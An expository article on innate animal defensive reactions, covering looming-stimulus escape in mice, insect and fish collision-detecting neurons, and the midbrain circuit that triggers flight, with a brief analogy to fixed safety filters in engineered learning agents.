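# Innate Fast Defensive Circuits and Fixed Safety Filters

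## What is an innate defensive reaction?

An innate defensive reaction is a protective response, such as freezing or flight, that an animal makes the first time it encounters a threat, without having learned about it. Biologists have described such reactions in insects, crayfish, fish, birds and mammals. Most of what they know about the mammalian brain circuits involved comes from laboratory mice, and much of that work relies on one simple test.

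Yilmaz and Meister (2013), in *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, put a mouse in a box about half a metre wide, with a computer monitor for a ceiling and a small opaque nest in one corner. The mouse had ten minutes to explore under a plain grey screen. Then a black disc appeared directly above it and grew from 2 to 20 degrees of visual angle in 250 milliseconds, much as the outline of a diving hawk would. The disc is a looming stimulus, an expanding dark shape that imitates an object on a collision course. Most of the ten mice ran for the nest, three of them before the disc had finished growing. The others froze. *Catch me if you can* points out that laboratory mice flee from such a disc even if they have never met a bird of prey.

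Later experiments gave similar figures. In *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse*, mice escaped from an overhead disc in 42 of 56 trials, with a median delay of 0.45 seconds, and froze in six. Whether mice run or freeze varies more than whether they react at all. Yilmaz and Meister moved their laboratory from Harvard to Caltech during their project. The Harvard mice always ran, but some of the Caltech mice froze, and the researchers suspected that a difference in housing was the cause.

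### Innate and learned

A defensive reaction is innate if the link between the stimulus and the response does not have to be learned. A mouse can run from a looming disc without ever having been harmed after seeing one. A learned defence depends on experience of harm following the stimulus, as when a rat freezes at a tone that has previously come just before an electric shock. In practice the distinction is harder to draw, for at least three reasons.

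Ordinary experience shapes innate reactions too. Narushima, Agetsuma and Nabekura (*Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice*, 2022) showed looming discs to mice of different ages. At 16 days old, shortly after their eyes open, 11 of 12 mice never escaped. At 28 days, mice escaped in about 66% of trials. Mice that spent the fourth week of life in darkness escaped in only 22% of trials, compared with 54% for mice kept in identical boxes with the lights on. The dark-reared mice also froze about four times as often. No mouse in either group had seen a looming disc before, so the difference cannot come from learning about predators. The reaction apparently needs some normal visual experience to mature.

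A second problem is that a response can appear at the first encounter and still be learned. Fanselow (2018), in *The role of learning in threat imminence and defensive behaviors*, calls the assumption that such a response must be innate "the myth of the first time". Rats freeze after their first electric shock because they have learned, in a single trial, to fear the place where it happened. For many years researchers took this freezing for an innate reaction to shock, but a rat shocked the moment it enters the box does not freeze afterwards. It has had no time to take in the box, so it has nothing to connect with the shock. Rats do not freeze at a cat either if they enter the chamber at the same moment as the cat. Fanselow concludes that evolution mostly supplied a very fast learning system, because genes would have to carry far more information to encode every predator in all its variations.

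Fanselow's objection is fairly weak against the looming reaction. The disc causes no pain that a mouse could associate with it, and some mice were already running before the first expansion ended, which leaves almost no time for learning. The objection is stronger against claims that reactions to cats or snakes are innate, because an animal's first response could depend on something it learned seconds or months earlier. For instance, wild-born rhesus monkeys fear snakes, but laboratory-born monkeys do not until they have watched another monkey show alarm.

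A single behaviour can combine an innate trigger with learned content. In *Rapid Spatial Learning Controls Instinctive Defensive Behavior in Mice*, Vale, Evans and Branco (2017) put mice on a round platform with 20 holes, only one of which led to a shelter. When a dark disc expanded overhead, the mice ran almost straight to the right hole, even if that meant running towards the disc. They did not have to learn to flee when the disc expanded, but they did have to learn where the shelter was. A single earlier visit to it, in one case lasting only 18 seconds, was enough.

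That flexibility also separates flight from a reflex in the narrow sense, which is a fast, fixed link between a stimulus and one muscle or a small set of muscles, such as the blink when an insect flies at the eye. Yilmaz and Meister, however, suggest that the looming response can count as an essential reflex because it is fast and reliable. Evans, Stempel and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour*, treat escape as a decision because animals of many species adjust it to hunger, nearby food and the distance to a refuge.

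### The cost of learning by trial and error

Psychologists also classify behaviour by what controls it. Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, start from two laboratory procedures. In a Pavlovian procedure, a signal predicts an outcome, such as food, that arrives whatever the animal does. In an instrumental procedure, the outcome depends on the animal's action. The corresponding Pavlovian response is a built-in reaction released by a stimulus or by the prediction of an outcome, whether or not the reaction helps in that situation. An instrumental action is one the animal chooses because of what it has led to before or is expected to lead to. Innate defensive reactions are Pavlovian responses.

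Reinforcement learning is the standard mathematical account of instrumental learning, and engineers use the same methods to train artificial agents. The agent keeps a learned value for each action: an estimate, built from experience of reward and punishment, of how good that action is. Call it Q. After taking the action and receiving a reward r, the agent moves the estimate part of the way towards the result:

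Q(new) = Q(old) + η × (r − Q(old))

The learning rate η lies between 0 and 1. A policy, the rule an animal or artificial agent uses to choose an action in each situation, then turns values into choices. In the simple model Dayan and colleagues use, an agent with two options picks the first with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−μ(Q₁ − Q₂))), where a larger μ means a stronger preference for the option with the higher value. If the values are equal, the agent picks each option with probability 1/2. The agent doesn't need to be told which action is right, but in this scheme it learns about an action only by taking it.

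Suppose a mouse had to learn in this way whether to run or stay put under a swelling shadow. Both values start at zero, so it stays half the time. If staying led only to a painful peck (r = −1), then with η = 0.2 and μ = 5 the chance of staying would drop from 50% to 27% after one peck and to 14% after two. If the attack is fatal instead, the mice that stay die before they can update their values. The mice that run get home with r = 0, which leaves both of their values at zero, so they are still as likely to stay as to run at the next attack. After five attacks about 3% of the mice are left, and they still have no preference for running. Counting a safe arrival as a reward would improve the survivors' later choices, but half the population would still die at the first attack.

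The toy model leaves out a lot, including learning by watching others, but it shows why natural selection would favour animals born with some defences. Dayan and Seymour's *Values and actions in aversion* describes a trade-off between instrumental control, which can discover arbitrary actions but has to learn them, and Pavlovian responses, which are ready-made but inflexible. Both mammals and birds have innate defences. Queen Mary University of London's *Chicks born with ability to distinguish and avoid different dangers* reports that newly hatched chicks flee or freeze in response to different dangers without having learned to.

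### Defence reactions and predatory imminence

In *Species-specific defense reactions and avoidance learning* (1970), the psychologist Robert Bolles argued that fear restricts an animal to a small set of species-specific defence reactions, such as freezing and fleeing. These work the first time an animal needs them, and experience does little to change their form. Most researchers at the time instead explained defence as trial and error, in which a frightened animal tries various things until one reduces its fear, and the relief strengthens that response.

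His view also helps explain some uneven results in avoidance experiments. In one common set-up, a rat can avoid a shock by moving to the other half of a box. Rats learn this quickly only if their predominant defence is compatible with the task. On his view, much of what looks like a newly learned action is an old defence that the rat now produces in response to a warning signal.

Most mammals have several of these reactions, so something has to determine which one appears. Fanselow and Lester proposed in 1988 that it depends on predatory imminence, meaning how close the prey perceives itself to be to being eaten. Physical distance is only part of this. Time and probability count as well, and so does the kind of predator: a gazelle flees from a lion sooner than from a hyena, as Fanselow Lab's *Predatory Imminence Continuum* notes. The scale has three stretches:

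- Pre-encounter defence begins when an animal enters a place where a predator might be, though it has detected none. Rats in this state reorganise their meals so that they spend less time exposed while eating about as much.
- Post-encounter defence follows once the animal has detected the predator. In rats the dominant response is freezing.
- Circa-strike defence occurs around the moment of contact, when the animal jumps, runs in bursts or thrashes.

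Fanselow matches the three stages to anxiety, fear and panic. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux disputes this link to feelings, arguing that the circuits for defensive behaviour are separate from those that produce conscious fear. The scale does not depend on the link.

Hoffman, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *Anxiety, fear, panic*, tried to measure all three modes in the same 16 mice. Some of the mice first received ten foot shocks over an hour. In an open arena the next day, these mice explored more slowly for one early minute, but they avoided the lit end no more than the others did. All 16 mice then received a single shock in a different box, and the previously shocked mice froze more when they returned to it. Back in the original box, where these mice were already freezing, a burst of white noise made them suddenly active, while mice that had never been shocked in that box barely reacted.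 The noise result fits the scale best, since the same stimulus had very different effects depending on how threatened the animal already was. The evidence for the pre-encounter stretch is much weaker, and the experiment used shocks and noise, with no predator.

*Space, Time, and Fear* gives the scale a computational interpretation, in which nearby threats call for a small set of reflexive actions and distant ones leave time for planning. A looming disc is presumably near the urgent end, although a mouse with a nest close by can still choose between running and staying still.

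### The main brain regions

The neural pathway that makes a mouse run from a shadow can be short. It starts in the retina, the light-sensitive sheet at the back of the eye, where some output cells respond strongly to dark, expanding shapes. In rodents, the retina's main target is the upper part of the superior colliculus (SC), according to *An ethologically relevant paradigm to assess defensive response*. The SC is a layered midbrain structure that directs orienting and defence. Its counterpart in fish and frogs is the optic tectum.

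Nerve fibres run directly from the SC to the periaqueductal gray, the grey matter around the midbrain's fluid channel. Its upper part, the dorsal periaqueductal gray (dPAG), contains excitatory neurons that trigger escape in mice. Activity in the lower part produces freezing. A signal can therefore pass from the eye to the neurons that trigger escape without going through the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which supports detailed perception and planning.

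Other regions connect to this route. The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, helps regulate hunger and hormones, and in rodents it also contains a defensive system that receives signals about predator odours. The thalamus, a relay hub in the middle of the brain, receives input from the SC, and one of these connections appears to matter for freezing in mice. The amygdala is a group of nuclei in the temporal lobe involved in learning about and responding to threats. It drives freezing in response to learned danger signals through its connections to the lower periaqueductal gray, but Evans and colleagues note that responses to innate threats do not necessarily rely on it. Many areas of the rodent cortex also project to the midbrain defence network. They could supply information about the surroundings, such as where the shelter is, but when Evans and colleagues reviewed the field, nobody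 knew which areas did so.

### Recording, stimulation and inactivation

Different kinds of experiment support different conclusions about what a brain region does. In recording experiments, researchers measure the activity of neurons while an animal faces a threat, such as a shadow. If the neurons fire just before a mouse runs, they may be driving the run, responding to the shadow, or preparing the muscles.

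Stimulating neurons is a more direct way to test whether they cause a behavior. Experimenters can activate the neurons with electric current, a chemical or, after a genetic modification, light. If the animal then flees with no threat present, the experiment shows that activity in those neurons can produce flight. It does not show that a real threat triggers flight through the same neurons, because artificial activity can be stronger than natural activity and can spread to connected regions.

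Inactivation tests whether a region or connection is needed for a reaction by temporarily silencing it with a drug, light or an engineered receptor. A lesion tests the same thing through permanent damage. If the mouse then ignores the looming disc but can still see and run, the region was necessary. If the mouse still flees as before, the result is harder to interpret, because another route may have taken over.

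Evidence from all of these methods implicates the SC in defence. *The neural circuits of innate fear* reports that overhead shadows activate it, electrical and chemical stimulation of it produce defensive behaviour, and damage to it impairs defence. The evidence is often less complete. *Periaqueductal gray activates antipredatory neural responses in the amygdala of foraging rats* describes recordings from neurons in rats that faced a charging robot, and stimulation of the dPAG in rats with no experience of the task. The stimulated rats fled, and activity in their amygdala rose. Signals from the dPAG can therefore excite the amygdala, whereas many accounts have signals passing from the amygdala to the dPAG. Stimulation alone cannot show that a rat needs this connection to flee from the robot.

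Behavioural evidence is mixed on how far the circuits for innate defence work independently of learned value. In *Economic and social modulations of innate decision-making in mice*, foraging mice encountered looming discs on their way to water or sugar. During the first trials, their response depended mostly on the strength of the threat. Later, a better reward made them defend themselves less against a weak threat but flee more directly from a strong one.

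The other question, from engineering, is which parts of a safety filter should stay fixed and which would be safer if they could change with experience. A safety filter is a separate process that checks each action a policy proposes and changes any that would lead to a forbidden outcome. Some filters stay fixed while the policy is trained on reward. Animals also combine innate defences with learned behaviour, and how their circuits divide the work may suggest an answer.

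## How does an animal detect an approaching object in time to escape?

An object on a collision course looks larger as it approaches, and its apparent size grows faster the closer it gets. How much warning the animal gets depends on whether its detector responds to the object's apparent size, the speed at which that size grows, or a combination of the two.

### The geometry of an approach

Suppose an object of half-width l heads straight for the eye at a constant speed v. When a time t remains before contact, the object is a distance vt away and covers the angle

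θ = 2 arctan(l / (vt))

The angle grows at the rate

θ′ = 2(l/v) / (t² + (l/v)²)

While an object approaching at constant speed is still far away, halving the time left before collision roughly doubles the angle it takes up in the animal's view and quadruples the rate at which that angle grows. Most of the expansion therefore happens just before collision.

Size and speed enter both formulas only through the ratio l/v. An object twice as wide that approaches twice as fast produces the same image at every moment, so a single eye cannot distinguish the two objects by how their images grow. Experimenters usually describe looming stimuli by this ratio, which has units of time. For an object with a half-width of 10 cm, it is 50 milliseconds (ms) at 2 m/s and 10 ms at 10 m/s.

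The simplest detector would trigger at a fixed angle. Solving the first formula for t gives the warning time:

t = (l/v) / tan(θ/2)

For an object with half-width l = 0.1 m and a trigger angle of 20 degrees, the detector responds when the object is 57 cm away, whatever its speed. That leaves 284 ms before contact at 2 m/s but only 57 ms at 10 m/s, so a fixed angle gives less warning of faster attackers. Lowering the angle to 10 degrees would roughly double both times, but the animal would also react to many things that are smaller or further away.

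A detector could instead divide the angle by its rate of growth. While the angle is small, θ ≈ 2l/(vt) and θ′ ≈ 2l/(vt²), so this ratio, tau, approximates the time to contact, t. The animal does not need to know the object's size, speed or distance. Tau overestimates the remaining time by about 2% when the object covers 20 degrees, 9% at 40 degrees and 57% at 90 degrees.

For the same object, the two triggers compare as follows:

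| | At 2 m/s | At 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Warning from a trigger at 20 degrees | 284 ms | 57 ms |
| Warning from a trigger at tau = 200 ms | 191 ms | 200 ms |
| Angle at which the tau trigger goes off | 29 degrees | 6 degrees |

The tau trigger gives nearly the same warning time at both speeds, but it is harder to build. At 10 m/s it has to go off when the object is only 6 degrees wide and growing at about 29 degrees per second, and small errors in either measurement affect the ratio between them. Tau also assumes a constant speed, so a predator that accelerates arrives sooner than estimated.

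Ecologists have described both strategies in whole animals. Lunn, Blackwell and colleagues (2022), in *Can we use antipredator behavior theory to predict wildlife responses*, distinguish between animals that flee when a threat comes within a certain distance and animals that flee when a certain time remains before it arrives. For an object of a given size, fleeing at a fixed visual angle means fleeing at a fixed distance. The paper also describes an experiment in which brown-headed cowbirds watched a simulated vehicle approach and failed to avoid it at speeds above 120 km/h, which cars often exceed on motorways.

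According to *Seeing what is coming* (1999), certain pigeon neurons seem to signal the time remaining before a collision. The best-studied insect neurons respond to the object's visual angle instead.

### The locust's collision detector

A locust has a large neuron behind each eye, the lobula giant movement detector, which fires vigorously when an object approaches. Each of its impulses triggers one in a second neuron, whose thick axon runs to the motor centres for jumping and flight. *Computation of Object Approach by a Wide-Field, Motion-Sensitive Neuron* (Gabbiani, Krapp and Laurent, 1999) recorded from this second neuron while locusts watched dark squares expand on a monitor as if approaching. The ratio of each simulated object's half-size to its speed, l/v, was between 5 and 50 ms.

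The firing rate rose as the square grew, peaked and then fell. In each locust, the peak came a fixed time after the square reached a certain angular size. The delay was 15 to 35 ms and the angle 15 to 40 degrees, depending on the animal. The angle did not change with the square's actual size or speed, and large changes in contrast, background brightness and body temperature made little difference.

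Gabbiani and colleagues found that the firing rate depended on a product of two terms, both delayed by those few milliseconds:

θ′ × e^(−αθ)

Here α is a constant for each neuron. The first factor raises the firing rate as the object's edges speed up, and the second lowers it as the object appears larger. Setting the derivative of the product to zero shows that it peaks when t = α(l/v), which means that tan(θ/2) = 1/α. This last equation doesn't include the object's size or speed, so a neuron's firing rate peaks at the same angle θ for every object.

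The delay makes the problem of fast attackers worse. One of the recorded neurons had a threshold of 24 degrees and a delay of 27 ms. By the formula, its firing peaks 208 ms before contact when l/v is 50 ms, but only 20 ms before contact when l/v is 10 ms. When l/v is 5 ms, the peak comes just after contact.

Researchers disagree about where the multiplication happens. In the experiments in *Multiplicative computation in a visual neuron sensitive to looming*, which manipulated inhibition at different points, inhibition acting directly on the detector mattered most. This suggests that the detector itself multiplies. *Non-Linear Neuronal Responses as an Emergent Property of Afferent Networks* proposes that the response emerges from the network feeding the detector. For an image that grows at a constant rate, multiplication predicts firing that only declines, while the network model predicts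 a peak. Earlier recordings with such an image showed a fast rise, a peak and a slower decline. That looks more like the network model, but a brief rise doesn't rule out multiplication, because no real neuron could reach its maximum instantly.

A locust has to tense opposing leg muscles for about 100 ms before it can take off. *Decision Making and Behavioral Choice during Predator Avoidance* describes recordings in which the detector's firing rose while the locust prepared to jump, peaked while the muscles pulled against each other, and fell below a tenth of its peak around take-off, so the peak is not a simple command to jump. If a jump requires this sequence, the locust cannot jump in time to escape an object when the firing peaks only 20 ms before contact.

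### Giant neurons in flies and fish

A fruit fly's fastest escape depends on its giant fibres, a pair of neurons whose wide axons run from the brain to the nerve cord. *The Drosophila escape motor circuit shows differential vulnerability to aging* reports that two types of visual neuron, LC4 and LPLC2, provide 98.5% of the synapses that a giant fibre receives directly from the optic lobes. LC4 neurons signal how fast an image expands, and LPLC2 neurons signal its size. *From Photons to Behaviors* adds that LPLC2 neurons respond selectively to movement outwards from a centre because of how their branches are arranged. A giant fibre fires when a rapidly expanding image spans about 40 degrees of the fly's view.

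In *Shorter-duration escapes driven by Drosophila giant interneurons promote survival during predation*, Chai, Morrow and colleagues (2025) tested whether the giant fibres help flies survive a real predator. They put 100 flies with silenced giant fibres and 100 control flies in a box with ten wild-caught damselflies for eight hours. Across repeated trials, the damselflies ate more silenced flies than controls. In separate video recordings, silenced flies escaped attacks about half as often as controls, although that comparison rests on only 31 attacks.

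The giant fibres have wide axons that conduct quickly, but they seem to help the fly by shortening its take-off rather than by letting it react sooner. When Chai and colleagues showed flies looming discs, flies with silenced giant fibres began to take off no later than controls but took longer to leave the ground. A take-off driven by the giant fibres lasts less than 7 ms from the first wing movement, and the silenced flies almost never took off that fast. The time saved matters because an attacking damselfly is only about 3 mm away when its head covers 40 degrees of the fly's view. At the average peak attack speed of 0.167 m/s, it would close that gap in about 18 ms.

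Signals other than vision also influence when a giant fibre fires. In *The Drosophila connectome reveals axo-axonic synapses on descending neurons*, Ceballos, Lopez and colleagues (2026) searched a complete wiring map of a male fly's nerve cord for synapses onto the axons of descending neurons, which carry commands down from the brain. Half of the 1,314 descending neurons received such synapses from at most one neuron, but the giant fibre received them from 97. Eight of those 97 belong to a single type that connects almost exclusively to the giant fibres.

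The researchers then stimulated the giant fibres of five flies electrically, just below the strength needed to fire them reliably. The jump and flight muscles responded about 20% of the time. When the researchers also activated the eight-neuron group with light, the muscles responded almost every time. Light did not have this effect in flies without a working light-sensitive channel. The result suggests that the fly could become readier to jump without a change in its visual neurons. The experiment does not show what normally activates the eight neurons. The genetic method also labelled a few neighbouring cells, and the map comes from one fly and omits electrical synapses.

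The Mauthner cell, a large neuron in the hindbrain, plays a similar part in fish. Its direct input comes from hair cells, which respond to sound and movement. Its axon crosses to the other side of the body and activates the muscles that bend the fish into a C shape, away from the threat. Evans and colleagues note that this wiring lets a fish start its escape within milliseconds. Zebrafish larvae can escape just as quickly from a purely visual looming stimulus, and activity in their optic tectum encodes the critical image size that triggers the escape. According to Chai and colleagues, giant neurons speed up the first movement in zebrafish and crayfish, but not in the fly.

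### What makes a mouse run

Mice have no known equivalent of these giant neurons for looming, so researchers began with behaviour and worked back to the retina. Yilmaz and Meister tested 40 mice in four groups of ten. In their standard stimulus, a black disc expanded overhead 15 times, with half-second pauses. They counted a run to the nest as a rapid escape if it began less than a second after the disc appeared.

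One group of mice saw three other displays before the black disc, so any habituation would have weakened the response to the black disc most. The mice did not escape rapidly from an expanding white disc, a shrinking white disc (whose dark edges move inwards), or a disc that darkened without changing size. Some did go to the nest during these displays, but later and less often than with the black disc. The black disc had no effect when it expanded on a monitor below the floor. An effective stimulus apparently needs a dark edge that moves outwards in the upper part of the visual field.

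Later experiments found that mice also respond defensively to some stimuli other than expanding overhead discs. In *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse*, discs expanding on a side monitor made mice escape in 36 of 68 trials, but the median delay was 1.79 seconds, about four times that for overhead discs. Bohl, Gope and colleagues (2023), in *Off Starburst Amacrine Cells in the Retina Trigger Looming-Evoked Fear Responses*, showed 25 mice a white circle shrinking on a black background. Two fled and 13 froze. None of six mice fled or froze when the whole screen suddenly darkened.

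Familiarity with the arena also affects whether a mouse flees. When Bohl and colleagues let mice explore the arena on the day before the test as well as on the day itself, all 39 fled from a disc that expanded ten times. Without the extra day, only two of 13 fled, and most of the others reared up on their hind legs. A mouse that does not flee may therefore still have detected the disc.

How a mouse responds depends strongly on how fast the disc expands. Yilmaz and Meister tried speeds from 0.35 to 350 degrees per second and saw rapid escapes only at 35. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A simple threat-detection strategy in mice*, found that flight was most likely between 57 and 320 degrees per second. Mice tended to freeze at slower speeds and to rear at speeds above 453 degrees per second. The two studies agree if the earlier figure of 35 is the speed of one edge of the disc. It probably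 is, because the standard black disc in that study widened by 72 degrees per second, with each edge moving at half that speed.

Size also matters, and the most effective disc grew from 10 to 40 degrees. Yang and colleagues call this combination of sizes and speeds the "alert range" and tested it with simulated natural objects. A kite (l/v = 25 ms) and an owl (67 ms) made mice flee to the refuge, while a fly (2 ms) and a dragonfly (5 ms) did not. The difference is explained by how long each image would stay within both the size and speed limits on a direct approach: about 180 ms for the owl, about 130 ms for the kite, only 15 ms for the dragonfly, and not at all for the fly. The speed limits are approximate because they come from small groups of 6 to 14 mice and the analysis treated up to five trials per mouse as independent.

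### The retinal cells involved

The retina's output neurons, the ganglion cells, come in dozens of types that respond to different features of a scene. The failure of white discs to trigger escape points to OFF cells, which respond to darkening. Yilmaz and Meister also inferred from the effect of speed that the relevant cells respond only briefly. Many OFF cells monitor a patch of the scene about 10 degrees wide. An edge moving at 35 degrees per second crosses that patch in about 0.3 seconds, while an edge at a tenth of that speed takes about 3 seconds. A cell with a sustained response would fire in both cases, but a cell with a brief response would fire strongly only for the faster edge, and only the faster edge made mice run.

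Mice made fewer rapid escapes when the background was striped or chequered. These patterns shift across the retina as the mouse moves. This result would be expected if the escapes depend on W3 ganglion cells, which stop responding when the whole scene moves. W3 cells are also concentrated in the lower retina, which receives light from overhead.

Selectivity for looming may arise one step earlier. *Dendritic and parallel processing of visual threats in the retina* reports that the VG3 amacrine cell, a neuron that connects other cells within the retina, responds strongly to looming but not to related kinds of motion. The VG3 cell excites W3 cells and one type of OFF alpha ganglion cell. Reviewing earlier work, Bohl and colleagues note that destroying cells in this pathway eliminates defensive responses to looming.

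Their own experiment suggests that starburst amacrine cells, which help the retina detect the direction of motion, are also involved. After the researchers injected a toxin that kills these cells, about half of the mice stopped reacting to the looming disc. Both halves of the mice had lost many ON starburst cells, which respond to brightening, but only the unresponsive mice had lost most of the OFF type. The amount of damage varied by chance, so this is a correlation across mice. General motion blindness is an unlikely explanation, because the reflex of following moving stripes also weakened or disappeared in mice that still fled from the disc. The VG3 and starburst results are compatible if the reaction needs both sets of cells.

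The ganglion cells that Yilmaz and Meister proposed as possible detectors of an approaching object all send their axons to the superior colliculus. Their signals contribute to activity there that must cross a threshold before the mouse runs.

### How quickly different animals react

Published latencies range from milliseconds to more than a second, but they measure different intervals.

| Animal | Interval | Time | Source |
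|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | Detection to start of an escape driven by the Mauthner cell | A few ms | Evans and colleagues |
| Fruit fly | First wing movement to leaving the ground, with giant fibres | Under 7 ms | Chai and colleagues |
| Locust | Threshold angle to peak firing of the detector | 15–35 ms | Gabbiani and colleagues |
| Mouse | Appearance of an overhead disc to start of flight, fastest animals | Under 250 ms | Yilmaz and Meister |
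| Mouse | Overhead disc to escape, median | 450 ms | *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse* |

A complete reaction in the locust takes much longer than the neural delay in the table. *Responses of a locust visual interneuron* cites 214 ms from the stimulus to an avoidance movement in flight, which is close to the reaction time of the fastest mice. The mouse figures include time during which the disc was still too small to be alarming. If a mouse waits until the disc covers 10 degrees, about 110 ms pass before that point in Yilmaz and Meister's display, so the fastest mice would have needed less than 140 ms after it.

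Whether this is fast enough depends on the predator. By the warning-time formula, the simulated owl spans 10 degrees of the mouse's visual field 762 ms before contact, and the simulated kite 286 ms before. A mouse that started to run 450 ms later would be moving before the owl arrived, but the kite would already have reached it.

### Harmless objects that set off the detector

An expanding disc on a laboratory monitor can trigger escape when nothing is approaching, and harmless objects in nature can cause similar false alarms. A dead leaf 5 cm across that drifts towards an animal at 0.5 m/s has an l/v of 50 ms, the same as a 20 cm wide predator at 2 m/s. If the leaf is dark against the sky, its image grows in exactly the same way. Size and speed limits exclude many small insects, but they can also exclude real dangers. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, a simulated falling apple made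 mice move faster but did not send them to the refuge.

Responding only to dark objects prevents some other false alarms. The locust's main detector responds to both bright and dark approaching objects, and to small objects that move past. A second detector is not excited by objects lighter than the background, according to *Two identified looming detectors in the locust*.

An animal's own movement also causes looming. *Optic flow based spatial vision in insects* points out that an obstacle or a landing site expands on the eye when an insect flies towards it. Motion across the whole visual field inhibits the locust's main looming detector, and this inhibition should suppress many of these signals. In fruit flies, the response also depends on what the fly is doing. *Visual motion sensitivity in descending neurons in the hoverfly* describes two types of looming-sensitive neuron whose activation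 makes a standing fly take off and a flying one extend its legs to land.

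## How does the mouse midbrain decide to flee?

A mouse that has noticed a looming disc does not always run, and it may flee from a faint disc on one trial but ignore the same disc on the next. As Evans and colleagues recount, the ecologists Ydenberg and Dill argued in 1986 that prey do not necessarily flee as soon as they see a predator. Much of the older literature had treated the moment an animal flees as the moment it detects the predator. Some step after detection must determine whether and when the animal runs.

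In 2018, Tiago Branco's laboratory in London traced that step in mice to a connection between two midbrain regions. The laboratory proposed that excitatory neurons in the deep layers of the medial SC, which processes visual input from overhead, become more active as the stimulus becomes more threatening. Their connection to the dPAG is so weak that only strong and lasting activity makes excitatory dPAG neurons fire, which causes the mouse to run.

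### Threat in the colliculus, escape in the dPAG

The experimenters made the disc more or less threatening by changing its contrast, meaning how dark it was against the background. At higher contrast, mice fled more often, set off sooner and ran faster. These relationships were the same in the first and second halves of the trials, so habituation is unlikely to explain them.

The group gave the neurons a protein that glows more brightly when a cell is active and filmed them through a small lens in the brain while the mice moved freely. In the medial SC, activity reflected the strength of the threat, and how steeply activity rose was related to how soon the mouse ran. After a series of high-contrast discs, mice sometimes bolted for the shelter with nothing on the screen. SC activity alone predicted these escapes better than chance 2.1 seconds before they began. At the moment of departure,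 the prediction scored 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The signal in the deep SC therefore does not just reproduce the image on the retina.

Activity in the dPAG rose when the mice escaped, and it rose more when they ran faster. It was much lower in six ordinary runs during foraging than in six escapes at a similar speed, so running alone did not produce the rise. SC activity was also related to escape speed, but much less clearly.

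The activity of a single neuron was a poor predictor of what the mouse would do. Cells in the dorsal periaqueductal gray (dPAG) that responded during escapes did so on only 28% of trials on average, and about 14% of the imaged dPAG cells were active on any one trial, so the decision must depend on many cells together.

Branco's group concluded that the excitatory dPAG neurons encode only the choice to escape. That is probably too narrow for the region as a whole. *Dorsal periaqueductal gray ensembles represent approach and avoidance states* reports recordings from the dPAG of mice that explored a raised maze or faced a rat. Some cells responded differently in the open arms of the maze than in the walled ones. The cells that were more active in the walled arms were also more active when the rat was more threatening, and their activity rose during both freezing and escape. Some dPAG activity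 therefore seems to reflect how much danger the mouse is in, regardless of how it responds.

### Silencing the regions one at a time

Branco's group next tested which brain regions the mice needed to escape. They infused muscimol, a drug that silences neurons for a few hours, and showed the mice a threatening disc.

| Region silenced | Mice | Effect on escape | Other effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| dPAG | 7 | Abolished | Mice froze instead |
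| Medial SC | 10 | Abolished | Freezing did not change significantly (P = 0.051) |
| Amygdala | 4 | No significant change in probability (P = 0.37) | Slower escapes |
| Primary visual cortex | 4 | No significant change in probability (P = 0.5) | Slower escapes |

Mice without a working dPAG still treated the disc as a threat, since they froze, but mice without a working medial SC lost their defensive responses. This is consistent with the SC detecting the threat and the dPAG then triggering flight. The drug did not change how fast the mice ran while exploring, and infusing the liquid without the drug, in five mice per region, had no significant effect on escape.

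The amygdala and visual cortex experiments could easily have missed a moderate drop in escape probability. With two groups of four animals, an exact rank test cannot give a P value below about 0.03, even if every animal in one group scores lower than every animal in the other. The experiments do show that mice can still flee from a looming disc with either region silenced, and that both regions normally make the flight faster.

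Muscimol silences every type of neuron it reaches. For a more selective test, the group put a light-sensitive channel only in excitatory neurons. In brain slices, light cut the firing of these cells by 88%. Nine mice with the channel in the deep medial SC still escaped on 18% of trials with the light on, and those escapes were slower than usual. Light in either region did not change ordinary movement.

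### A weak connection between the two regions

A modified rabies virus, which travels backwards across a single synapse, showed which SC cells connect directly to the excitatory dPAG neurons. It labelled 1,770 SC cells in three mice, about 83% of them in the medial half of the SC on the same side. Most of the labelled cells in the medial SC were excitatory. Viral tracing revealed no connection in the other direction, although it might have missed one.

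When the researchers activated SC fibres in slices of midbrain, the currents in dPAG neurons were surprisingly small and often failed to appear. This weak connection keeps stray activity in the SC from setting off an escape, but two properties allow a real threat to trigger one. The synapse strengthens briefly with use, so later impulses in a rapid series have more effect than the first. SC neurons also excite one another, which amplifies their activity and keeps it going after the initial input.

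To test whether mice need this connection, the group put an engineered receptor in the SC cells and infused its activating drug into the dPAG, near the cells' endings. In slices, the drug reduced transmission at the synapse by 71% without impairing the SC cells' firing. In three mice, it blocked escape from the looming disc. This partial loss of input removed most of the behaviour, as expected if the input must exceed a threshold to trigger escape.

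Stimulation experiments also suggested that the SC drives escape through the periaqueductal gray, but a newer result makes them harder to interpret. In 2018, Branco's group activated excitatory neurons in the medial SC with light, and mice ran for shelter. Silencing the periaqueductal gray stopped this in three mice, while silencing the parabigeminal nucleus, another target of the SC, did not in three others. Then *A shared speed encoding model for running and backing away behaviours* (2026) reported that stimulating SC neurons that project to the dPAG made mice back away and stop. They ran only after the light went off. The 2018 pulse trains lasted only a quarter of a second (ten pulses at 40 per second), so experimenters could have mistaken such a rebound for a slow response to the stimulation itself. The two studies may also disagree because they stimulated different sites within the SC.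 Either way, the evidence that the connection is necessary still holds, because it comes from mice that failed to flee from a real image when the synapse was blocked.

### The threshold in numbers

The 2018 group described its behavioural results with a model that compares a varying threat level with an escape threshold. A leaky integrator simply illustrates how such a model works. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

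Let x be the accumulated evidence of threat and I the strength of the input. The input pushes x up, and x drains away at a rate set by a time constant τ:

dx/dt = I − x/τ

If x starts at zero and the input is steady, then

x(t) = Iτ(1 − e^(−t/τ))

The evidence climbs quickly at first and then levels off at Iτ. The animal flees when x reaches the threshold h, which happens at

t = −τ ln(1 − h/(Iτ))

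If Iτ is no greater than h, the evidence never reaches the threshold and the animal stays where it is. With τ = 0.5 seconds, the times to escape are as follows:

| Input | Threshold 1 | Threshold 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | Never |
| 2.2 | 1.20 s | Never |
| 3 | 0.55 s | 0.90 s |
| 4 | 0.35 s | 0.49 s |
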